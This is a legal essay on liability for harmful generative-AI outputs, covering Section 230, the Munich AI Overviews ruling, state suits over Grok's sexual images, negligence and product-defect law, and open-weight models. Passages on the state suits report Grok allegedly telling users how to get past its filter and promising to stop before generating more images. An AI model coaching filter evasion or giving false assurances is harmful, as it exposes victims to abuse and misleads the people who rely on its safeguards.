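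Some people benefit from a wrong unwillingly. If a criminal uses stolen money to repaint an old man's house as a surprise, the old man can't return the paint, and making him sell his house to repay the victim would be harsh. Avia Pasternak's *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014) concentrates on people who accept such benefits voluntarily. Making them repay the victim is much less unfair, because a person who could have refused the gain can't complain that others forced it on her.

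Critics can still object that who benefits from a harm is often a matter of luck, and that a rich neighbour who gained nothing could help the victim more easily than a poor one who gained a little. This is a good argument for public compensation funds, but it doesn't show that the niece may keep the bicycle, because the owner has a claim to that particular bicycle and not just to help from somebody.

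An AI developer differs from both the niece and the old man because it gains from a continuing sale that it chose to make. It sets the price and can end the contract. Once it knows that a particular account is producing unlawful images, it accepts each further payment voluntarily. But by continuing the service, it also knowingly helps the wrongdoer continue the harm, which is a stronger reason to hold it responsible than the 5 cents. The argument from benefit adds most for the period before the developer knew. It supports making the developer give up the money it innocently earned then, but not making it pay for the victims' whole loss.

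### The test cases

In the licensed app case, the developer makes a direct and measurable gain of $1,000 a month. It could be liable under a rule like copyright's, because it charges for each image and can refuse any of them. Under a rule like the trafficking statute's, selling on standard terms would probably not count as participation, but it might if an account manager had spent years helping the app grow. Under unjust enrichment, the developer should at least give up its profit from images it now knows were unlawful. Dividing $400 fairly among thousands of victims may be impossible, so the developer could pay the money to an organisation that helps them.

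The stranger who downloaded the model paid nothing and added almost nothing to its popularity, so his victim would have no identifiable profit to claim. The developer may still have gained a great deal from the combined interest of thousands of people like him. Records showing that it had removed a safeguard to attract them would be useful evidence in a claim about how it designed the model. They wouldn't make the developer liable under copyright's rule, because it can't supervise what people do with their copies.

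The rival candidate may gain far more from the supporter's video than any developer does, but her gain is almost impossible to take away. A court can't easily establish that the fake confession changed the result, and removing her from office would also overrule people who voted for her for other reasons. If she had no part in the video, she benefits innocently, and perhaps unwillingly, on the day it appears. Once she knows it is fake, she has a moral duty to say so publicly, even if no law requires it, because her silence would help preserve a false belief that benefits her. If she repeats the confession in a speech, she accepts the benefit and begins to commit a wrong of her own.

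The toolmaker might have earned a $20 subscription from the group. Refunding it would do nothing for the candidate who lost.

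## Whose content an AI output is

Backpage earned money from advertisements for trafficked children, but American courts repeatedly refused to hold it liable because other people had supplied the advertisements. They applied Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. An AI developer qualifies for the same protection only if its model's output counts as somebody else's content, so a court may have to decide who made the output before it considers what the developer knew, controlled or earned.

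### What Section 230 protects

The law traditionally treated carriers and publishers differently, as Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) explains. A phone company is not liable for what callers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints. Early online services fitted neither description well. In 1991 a federal judge in New York held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York state judge held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, because it acted as a publisher by screening its message boards. The rulings meant that a service could reduce its risk by not moderating, and a crude control test would give AI developers the same bad incentive.

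Congress removed that incentive with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A separate provision protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith.

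To use the main protection, a defendant must show that it runs an "interactive computer service" (which includes almost any website or app), that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information comes from someone else.

The protection continues after the service learns about the harm. In 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who was not involved. Zeran received death threats and asked AOL several times to act. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that AOL was immune no matter how slowly it had responded. The judges feared that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

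Section 230 doesn't block federal prosecutions or copyright claims, so Cox could not use it as a defense against the record companies. In 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking claims, but the federal appeals court that covers California requires victims to show that the website's own conduct amounted to criminal trafficking. That would be hard for the Tennessee teenagers if a court treated their images as users' content.

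### The material-contribution test

A literal reading of "in part" would defeat the statute, because every website helps produce what appears on it, even if it only provides a text box. Most courts now use the test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008).

Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It made them state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it asked what they would accept in a flatmate. Two fair housing groups said this broke the laws against housing discrimination. The federal appeals court for the western states held that a website loses its immunity for content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of that content. Roommates.com wrote the questions, required answers and used them to decide which listings people saw, so it was not immune for doing so. It kept its immunity for an open comment box,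 where some users wrote that they wanted a flatmate of a particular race.

One example in the opinion is useful for AI. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's defamatory post is still immune. But if a user writes that a man did not steal a painting and the website deletes the word "not", the website has created the defamation and must answer for it.

A company that loses immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a flatmate.

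### Speech and profit

The best argument for Section 230 is that it protects users more than companies. Without it, services would probably remove accusations against anyone likely to sue. Some of those accusations are true, and the people making them often have no other way to reach the public. The statute also lets a service delete spam or harassment without taking on responsibility for everything it leaves up.

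Critics answer that the same immunity protects companies that ignore serious abuse. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent about 1,100 men to his home and workplace, some of them expecting violent sex. Herrick said that he and others complained to Grindr around 100 times. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of his claims, even though Grindr had a commercial interest in its users and could ban them.

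*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is the critics' most important victory so far. Nylah Anderson, who was 10, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended the video to her. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia let her mother sue over the recommendation. It relied on a Supreme Court ruling from the same summer that a platform's choices about how to compile other people's posts can be its own expression under the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that if the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, it was not information from another provider.

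A serious objection to that reasoning is that deciding what to publish is what publishers do, and Section 230 exists to stop courts from holding services liable as publishers. A newspaper also expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, but that doesn't mean it wrote them. The courts disagree on this point, since in 2025 the federal appeals court in Richmond held Facebook immune in a case about its recommendation algorithm.

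A developer's claim to immunity for AI outputs is weaker than TikTok's in *Anderson*, because TikTok did not make the video. A court could reject that decision and still hold that a chatbot's answer is content from the company behind it.

### Is the model a neutral tool?

Baldocchi writes in *Defective by Design?* that Section 230 protects platforms offering generative AI services, but cites only the statute and a news article. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the opposite at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and so have Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote the statute. None of these statements binds a judge. The day after the Tennessee teenagers filed their suit, Miller (2026) reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that it could test the law's limits.

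The argument for immunity is that the user decides what to ask for and the model puts every request through the same process, so the model is a neutral tool. Under *Roommates.com*, a company that offers a neutral tool does not answer for the unlawful content people make with it.

Whether the user chose the harmful part of an output depends on the request. A man who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version has chosen the harm, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a publisher is reputable has not asked it to make up a fraud accusation.

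*Roommates.com* also uses the word "neutral" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A search engine is neutral in that sense if it adds nothing to the illegality of what it finds, even if the user is looking for something unlawful. A model can treat all requests alike and still add the unlawful part itself, and its developer shapes what it adds. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a child.

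xAI itself does not describe Grok as a passive instrument when it challenges regulation. In April it sued Colorado over the state's AI law, calling the law an attempt to embed the state's "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). It is awkward to say that a model's answers express the company's outlook when a state regulates them, and belong to the user when they injure someone. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can have a view about how its model should reason without choosing any particular answer. But a judge who had accepted the first would probably be sceptical of the second.

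On the other side, victims point out that the model composes words or pixels that did not exist before. A user may supply ten words, and the system fills in about a million pixels. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible for the content even in part. Victims argue that this includes the developer, who therefore can't rely on immunity that covers only other people's content.

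Developers have a good reply to the part about pixels. The test under *Roommates.com* is whether the system supplied the part that makes the output unlawful, not just whether it contributed something. A model that makes a user's defamatory letter more polite has written most of the final words, but the accusation is still the user's.

A court also does not have to pick one author. A user and a developer can both be responsible for creating the same picture, just as a customer who orders a libellous cartoon and the artist who draws it can both be liable. Proof that the user asked for the picture is good evidence against the user, but much weaker evidence that the developer had no part in making it.

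#### Repetition, summaries and edits

The developer's claim that an output is someone else's content is strongest when the model repeats something word for word. If a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory sentence from a website and links to it, the accusation came from the website, and the chatbot has done roughly what a search engine does. The claim is weaker if the model reproduces a private email that entered its training data. Under a 2003 ruling, the original author must have provided the material for publication online, or in circumstances where a reasonable service would have thought it was meant for that.

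If ten reviews falsely say that a restaurant poisoned its customers and an AI summary repeats this, the system generated the wording but the reviewers made the accusation. An American court could reasonably grant immunity in that case. If the reviews praise the restaurant and the summary turns them into a story about food poisoning, the system has in effect reversed their meaning and introduced the accusation itself.

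Image edits are the hardest case for the developer to defend, although the user's intention is usually obvious. According to the Tennessee plaintiffs, the company's servers receive a lawful photograph and return an unlawful one. The user asked for the change but did not supply the false body, which appeared in no earlier image. A court applying *Roommates.com* should therefore find that the company materially contributed to the illegality. The result should differ if the user uploads an image that is already unlawful and asks only for better lighting.

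The developer can object that this assigns responsibility to a system that automatically obeyed instructions, whereas the website in the judges' example deleted "not" on its own initiative and Roommates.com wrote its questions deliberately. This is the developer's best argument, and a judge might accept it for a picture that no employee saw. But the statute's test is who is responsible for creating or developing the content, and it does not require that a person looked at it. If automation were enough for immunity, a company could become immune by replacing its illustrators with a model.

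#### When another company runs the product

In the licensed app case, the developer's servers still produce every picture. The app company adds its own instructions to the user's request, so it may also have helped to create the result, especially if it includes a hidden instruction to undress whoever appears in the photograph, but the developer has still contributed. The developer would probably not be immune, and the victim could then argue knowledge or negligence. She would still have to win that argument, because losing immunity doesn't by itself make the developer liable.

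The downloaded model is different because the developer's machines generate nothing. The stranger retrained the model and ran it at home, so the picture is his, even if the developer's work made it possible. A claim that the developer is the author would be weak. The victim would do better to argue that the developer should not have released the model in that form.

Schneier argues that companies, such as a review site that publishes AI summaries, should answer for AI as they would for human writers or agents. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The reasoning covers a company that offers the public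 an AI system under its own name, but doesn't settle whether the model's supplier should pay too.

In the supporter's video, the outside group wrote the false confession, and the AI tool supplied the face and voice that make it believable. If the candidate sues for defamation, the toolmaker can say the false statement came from the group. She can answer that nobody would have believed the words without her imitated voice, so the tool contributed the most damaging part.

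The rival candidate may be better protected than the toolmaker. Section 230 covers users of online services as well as providers, and in 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article attacking a doctor. A candidate who merely shares the group's video on social media may therefore be immune from a defamation claim, even if she knows the video is fake, but she would not be immune for repeating the confession in her own words.

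### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has decided that a company can be the author of what its AI system writes. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which are short generated answers that appear above its ordinary search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes how one of them falsely said that a publishing house ran subscription scams and operated under changing names. The publishing house and a related company, both part of a Munich media group, took Google to the regional court in Munich.

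The judges heard the case on 23 April 2026 and gave judgment on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, though most of the press reported it in June. They held Google directly liable and issued a preliminary injunction against repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had relied on the protection that German law gives to companies that host other people's content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons for refusing it:

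- The overviews speak in their own words.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- If the law treated them like search results, people injured by invented claims would have no remedy.

The second reason is the strongest, and it would probably also defeat immunity under *Roommates.com*. Google told The Decoder, for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but that doesn't explain an accusation that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first reason, taken alone, would make Google liable even for accurately summarizing someone else's lie, and an American court might well find Google immune in that case.

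The remedy argument depends on the second reason. When an overview repeats a website's accusation, the victim can sue the website. But the websites have done nothing wrong if the system invents the accusation, so the victim can sue only Google, as Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* explains.

Google also argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court answered that the overview was a complete statement that people could understand without reading further, and that Google was in effect calling its own feature unreliable. Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia had been more receptive to a similar argument in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Cason ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have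 taken the answer as fact, and because the journalist had not believed it. OpenAI won without needing Section 230, since ordinary defamation law can protect a company from liability for a false statement even when the company is its author.

The German judges also denied the overviews the free-speech protection that a person's opinions receive, because an algorithm had produced them. Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal and stressed that the ruling was not yet final. A regional court issued the decision in preliminary proceedings, so other German judges are free to disagree.

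Its practical effect could still be large. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on tests that found errors in about 10% of overviews and on more than 5 trillion searches a year. That is too high because many searches produce no overview, and few errors defame anyone. But if one error in 10,000 were defamatory, Schneier's figures would still imply more than 100,000 defamatory errors a day. Google can reduce the number by showing no overview when someone asks about a person or small business. Users would lose some convenience but still have the search results.

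### Protection with conditions

Section 230 protects a service even if it ignores a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information at a user's request is protected from liability for illegal content only if it doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. Someone seeking damages can also defeat this protection by showing that the company knew of facts that made the illegality obvious.

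A complaint counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The Act does not require services to monitor everything, and a company doesn't lose protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content. This avoids much of the problem that Prodigy faced, but it doesn't settle who the author is, since the rule covers information that a user provides. If a user posts a picture that Grok made, X is hosting the user's post, but the company will find it harder to call itself a host if Grok publishes the picture from its own account.

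The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, applies a similar idea to intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. It makes knowingly publishing them a crime. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

| Law | What it covers | What must the service do after a complaint? | What if it does nothing? |
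|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Most content that other people provide | Nothing | It normally stays immune |
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content stored for a user | Remove it quickly once it knows | It loses protection, and national law decides whether it is liable |
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent | Remove them within 48 hours | The Federal Trade Commission can take action |

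Baldocchi notes that the American law gives victims a faster way to get a picture removed, but no damages. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let victims claim $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly make or distribute such images. The bill would help against a known user with money, but less against a developer, which could deny knowing about the image.

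#### What a complaint can't undo

Both removal laws work best for harm that grows as more people see the content, and are much less useful when the harm is complete once the image exists. Making a sexual image of a real child is already a crime, and whoever made it may keep a copy or trade it privately. A "nudify" app that returns pictures only to the person who asked for them may not count as a platform under the Take It Down Act, which mainly covers services where users share content with the public.

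Fast removal doesn't always protect a website from liability, even for public posts. In a case the EU's highest court decided in December 2025, a stranger had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number, on a Romanian website. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the website could not use its protection as a host to avoid its duties under data protection law, and that it should have checked before publication whether an advertisement with such sensitive information came from the person it described.

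A victim also has to discover the image before she can complain. In the licensed app case, if victims discover one in 20 of each month's 20,000 unlawful images, complaints can deal with only 1,000 of them.

Complaints are more useful if they reach the developer of the AI that made the images as well as the company that hosts them. The developer can protect the victim from further images by closing the account responsible or refusing more edits of the same photograph, but a complaint helps only if the developer acts on it. Ashley St. Clair says she asked xAI publicly and privately to remove Grok's images of her but it didn't, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Baldocchi reports that St. Clair also alleges that Grok promised to stop and then generated many more.

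### The Virginia and Oregon suits

Virginia and Oregon have sued over Grok's images in a way that depends less on who made them. On 23 November 2026 their attorneys general, Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, filed separate suits in state courts in Richmond and Portland. The defendants are SpaceX, X and two companies that formerly used the xAI name. SpaceX bought xAI in February and rebranded it as SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. These were the first suits by states over Grok's images, according to the Reuters report carried in Claims Journal as *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), though Baltimore's complaint had already accused the companies of breaking the city's consumer protection law.

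Both states say the companies lied about safety. Virginia points to statements in January about stopping edits of real people in revealing clothes. Rankin reports that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the companies were slow to block workarounds that users shared openly. Virginia's investigators also found that Grok told users which words to avoid to get past the filter. Virginia says that when xAI restricted the function to paying customers, it did not end the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

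Oregon goes further, also accusing the companies of hiding known defects and calling it an unconscionable trade practice to offer the tool at all without adequate safeguards, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Rayfield said the companies "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones* (2026).

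| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main accusation | False claims about safeguards, and concealed risks | The same, and releasing the product without adequate safeguards |
| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | An injunction, restitution for consumers and the return of gains | An injunction and the return of gains |

A company's promise about its own filter is its own statement, whoever makes the images. Section 230 should therefore give it little help against the claims about false assurances. A 2024 appeals court ruling about Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, supports this. Yolo had promised to unmask and ban bullies. A 16-year-old boy killed himself after users bullied him, and his family and other users alleged that Yolo never kept its promise. The judges let the misrepresentation claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred claims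 that the app's anonymity made it a defective product.

SpaceX may use the second half of that ruling to argue that challenging Grok's release really means challenging what users did with it. Oregon can answer that Yolo only carried messages, while Grok makes the pictures. So Oregon doesn't have to treat SpaceX as the publisher of users' content, but the authorship dispute may come up again in SpaceX's defence.

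SpaceX puts the responsibility on users in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The company said the people who made this material did so "by deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get around its safeguards. It also said it had promptly tightened its protections, which are designed to block explicit images of minors or real people, and that it keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. SpaceX has sued at least two people for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

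The charge of deception depends on whether the company described its safeguards truthfully. Some users surely did try to defeat the filters, and no filter stops everyone, but that does more to explain the images than to answer the charge. In February, after the new limits, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented, and a user who says this openly isn't evading a filter. The company's better defence may be the wording of its promises, since in January it said it had blocked some images "where it's illegal", not everywhere.

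The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* says the state is seeking justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" and who relied on false reassurances. That description leaves out many victims, such as a girl who has never used X. The penalties would go to the state, but an injunction that improved the safeguards would protect her too.

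Suits over false promises also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that says nothing about safety can't misstate it, and the developer of a "nudify" model may openly advertise its lack of limits. Oregon's claim about hidden defects partly reduces that incentive, since a company can break the law by staying silent about a known danger. But it wouldn't reach a company that disclosed the danger and sold the product anyway. Only Oregon's claim against the release itself would, and to win that claim Oregon will have to show which safeguards the companies should have built.

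## Designing against foreseeable misuse

Anyone who sues a developer over missing safeguards has much the same burden as Oregon, because she has to identify what the developer itself did wrong. Since the developer's liability would be direct, she doesn't need to show that it employed its customer, conspired with him or wanted the harm. The customer's independence is not a defence in itself, but it matters when a court decides what caused the injury.

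### The elements of negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove duty, breach, causation and injury (Choi, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, 2024). American courts usually define the duty broadly, as not creating unreasonable risks for others, so most defendants don't dispute it. An AI developer might dispute it, because the law generally imposes no duty to stop a third party from doing harm. But there is an exception for defendants who actively increased the danger, and a company whose servers turn a yearbook photograph into a sexual image would struggle to argue that it merely failed to stop someone else.

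A developer breaches the duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. The standard is the same for a paid expert and an unpaid hobbyist, and copying the rest of the industry is no defence if the whole industry is careless. Choi thinks the looser standard that courts apply to doctors may suit AI better while its methods are changing quickly. Doctors can defend a treatment by showing that it follows an established practice in their field. But this approach could let a handful of AI companies set their own standard.

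Judges sometimes describe reasonable care as a comparison of costs. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

In the licensed app case, the filter described earlier stops 18,000 unlawful images a month and wrongly blocks 19,800 lawful ones. Suppose each unlawful image does $500 of harm, each wrongly blocked image is worth $2 to the customer, and the filter costs $10,000 a month to run. The filter prevents $9 million of harm a month at a cost of about $51,000, including $990 in lost lawful sales. A jury could easily find the developer careless for not using the filter.

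A stricter setting might catch 95% of the unlawful images but block 10% of the lawful ones. It would stop another 1,000 unlawful images and block another 178,200 lawful ones, at an extra cost of about $365,000. The stricter setting is worthwhile if each unlawful image does more than $365 of harm. Most people would put the harm far higher, so on these figures a developer could be careless even with a filter that stops 90% of the abuse. The result would change if the lawful images were worth much more than $2 each.

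The victim must also show that reasonable care would have prevented her own injury. If the missing filter would have stopped 90% of the unlawful images, it would more likely than not have stopped hers, which is normally enough. If the best available filter would have stopped only 40%, each victim would fall short of that standard, even though the filter would have prevented 8,000 images a month. The developer's records could solve this problem by letting an expert run the original photograph and request through the filter to see whether it blocks them.

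The type of injury can also be an obstacle to a negligence claim. Negligence law mainly covers bodily harm and property damage, and Choi notes that courts often reject claims for emotional distress alone, though they have become somewhat more flexible. Distress is usually the main injury from a sexual deepfake. The candidate in the supporter's video has lost votes and reputation, so she would do better to sue for defamation.

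### When a crime breaks the chain

A user's crime can be a superseding cause, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't escape liability because the stranger, not the hotel, attacked the guest. The California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 1975 to a radio station that offered cash to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station could expect the contest to make young drivers reckless, even though it hadn't told anyone to speed.

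Sexual images of real people are an equally obvious risk for a company that offers image editing. xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. Those figures are evidence that xAI looks for abuse and expects to find it. SpaceX also warned investors in a stock market filing that outsiders had used its AI "for improper purposes" and might do so again. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the filing. Such warnings are partly routine, and a statement from 2026 doesn't prove what xAI foresaw in 2025, when the alleged perpetrator in the Tennessee case made his images.

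A third party's act is more likely to break the chain of causation when the harm is of an unexpected kind. Suppose someone generates a picture of a beach house and uses it to advertise a holiday rental that doesn't exist. The developer knows that fraud happens, but nothing about the request suggests it, and no reasonable filter would block pictures of houses. The case is harder when a user tricks a model with a disguised request. Choi observes that courts have sometimes treated hijacking as foreseeable, and a trick that users share openly is easier to foresee than one an expert finds after weeks of work.

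Developers have a weaker argument when they blame the model itself. Choi finds it unpersuasive, because a company that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls has created the danger. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its own conduct didn't cause it, or that someone else was at fault. The statute therefore wouldn't prevent xAI from blaming the man who uploaded the photographs.

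### Product defects and safer alternatives

Under product liability law, a design can be defective even if the manufacturer built every copy exactly as planned. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) describes how the tests for design defects developed. An older test is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most American courts now weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. A stricter version of this test requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and kept the product's benefits.

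California uses both the expectations test and the comparison of risks and benefits. Once a plaintiff there shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The state's courts have also let bystanders sue since 1969, which matters for a girl who never used the app that altered her photograph.

The plaintiff must first persuade the court that the AI system is a product. Courts have traditionally not treated services or ideas as products. A federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide after readers ate poisonous mushrooms, because the claims concerned the book's contents. Sharkey would instead ask whether a company mass-produces something that can cause widespread harm, a test that would cover ChatGPT but perhaps not a system adapted for one law firm. Choi is more doubtful,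 because staff continually manage and adjust many AI systems after release, much as they would a service.

A developer can choose among several safer designs for an image generator. Some barely inconvenience honest users, and some are much easier than others to remove once a stranger has the weights.

| Safeguard | Cost to honest users | Can someone remove it from a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
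| Block requests to undress a person in a photograph | Small, since few lawful uses need this | Easily, if separate software does the blocking |
| Check finished pictures for nudity | It blocks some art and medical pictures | Easily, sometimes by changing one line of code |
| Train the model to refuse | It refuses some harmless requests | Yes, with further training |
| Remove nudity from the training data | The model may draw bodies less well | Not directly, but further training can teach it nudity |
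| Keep children out of the training data of a model that can depict nudity | It draws children badly or not at all | Not directly, but further training can teach it to draw them |

An alternative design has to be practical as well as safer. Minnesota's lawyers point out that a declaration xAI filed in court describes nudification as an image-editing feature the company can switch off selectively. That is good evidence that xAI could have offered Grok without that feature. A plaintiff generally can't use a company's later improvements to prove that its earlier design was defective, but she can use them to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

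A design doesn't have to stop every criminal. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a Tylenol capsule that someone had filled with cyanide. Two years later a federal judge ruled for the manufacturer because it had used three kinds of seal and no practical packaging could keep out a determined poisoner. An AI developer with several working filters could make a similar argument about a user who spent days getting past them. The argument would be much weaker if Grok did what the user asked without resistance.

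The toolmaker could have designed the tool used for the supporter's video to require proof of consent before imitating a candidate's face and voice. A hidden marker identifying the video as AI-generated would cost less, but it wouldn't alert voters who never checked for it. The rival candidate didn't design the tool, so nobody has a claim against her over its design.

### Suppliers of parts

A model inside another company's app is much like a component, such as a motor inside a saw. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, another influential summary of case law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product and that integration creates a harmful defect. A motor manufacturer is liable for a motor that catches fire, but it is liable for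 a missing blade guard on the saw only if its engineers helped design the saw that way.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known attempt to apply this rule to AI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked on the technology behind AI chatbots at Google, which later rehired them, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Google licensed the company's technology and provided the company with cloud services.

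Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google part in the app or shown that Google substantially participated in integrating one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the component claim against Google proceed. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed technology and intellectual property to the app, and that the app ran on Google's computing infrastructure and depended on it. Conway wrote that this "considerable level of involvement" supported Garcia's theory, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She dismissed only a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, but limited the product claims to defects in the app's design, excluding the ideas the chatbots expressed.

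Google told ABC7 News that the two companies were entirely separate and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*). At that stage, Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Her allegation about computing infrastructure is the weakest, because nearly every app rents servers from somebody. It strengthens her case only when combined with the claim that Google built the original model and helped to integrate it.

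The case ended before a trial could test those claims. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed Garcia's settlement with the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The May order therefore held only that the component theory was plausible, and no appeals court has reviewed it. The order also offers little guidance on criminal users, since the person using the app was the victim.

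The developer in the licensed app case sells on standard terms, so it hasn't participated in the app's design. It would have participated if its engineer had loosened a filter for the app's operator. Without that involvement, the victim has to argue that the model is a defective part because it lacks reasonable safeguards. Sharkey thinks a developer could be liable on that basis even if its contracts disclaim responsibility for whatever customers build.

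The developer might answer that it offered a filter and the app's operator declined it. In a 1999 case about a school bus without an optional reversing alarm, New York's highest court accepted a similar argument, because the bus company knew the alarm was available and was better placed than the manufacturer to judge whether it needed one. That reasoning works for a hospital that turns off a nudity filter to produce medical illustrations, but not for a "nudify" app, whose operator has no wish to protect the people in the photographs.

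### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use them, but it still decides what to release. Before release, it can train the model to refuse some requests and test what a hostile user could make the model do. Afterward, it can stop offering the download or ask hosting sites to remove altered versions, but neither step affects the copies people already have. The victim therefore has to find fault with something the developer did before the stranger downloaded the model.

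Developers can easily foresee that some people will remove a model's safeguards, since users have done this to many popular models. Yet foreseeability may not be enough to make them liable. In 1980 New York's highest court decided a case about a moulding machine whose owner had cut a hole in its safety gate to speed up production. A teenage worker reached through the hole and injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design a gate nobody could circumvent, even though it knew that this customer altered its machines.

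Later New York rulings limited that protection. In 1986 the court let a worker sue over a forklift whose manufacturer had designed its overhead guard to be removable. In 1998 it held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the danger of operating a machine without its guard, even when a customer's alteration defeats a design claim.

These cases suggest distinguishing AI safeguards that are easy to remove from those that take more work. A developer whose model has a separate software filter that anyone can switch off resembles the forklift manufacturer. One that trained its model on images without nudity is closer to the manufacturer of the moulding machine, because a third party must find suitable images and retrain the model to get around this. Choi likewise thinks a developer can better argue that the harm was unforeseeable if a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves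 very differently.

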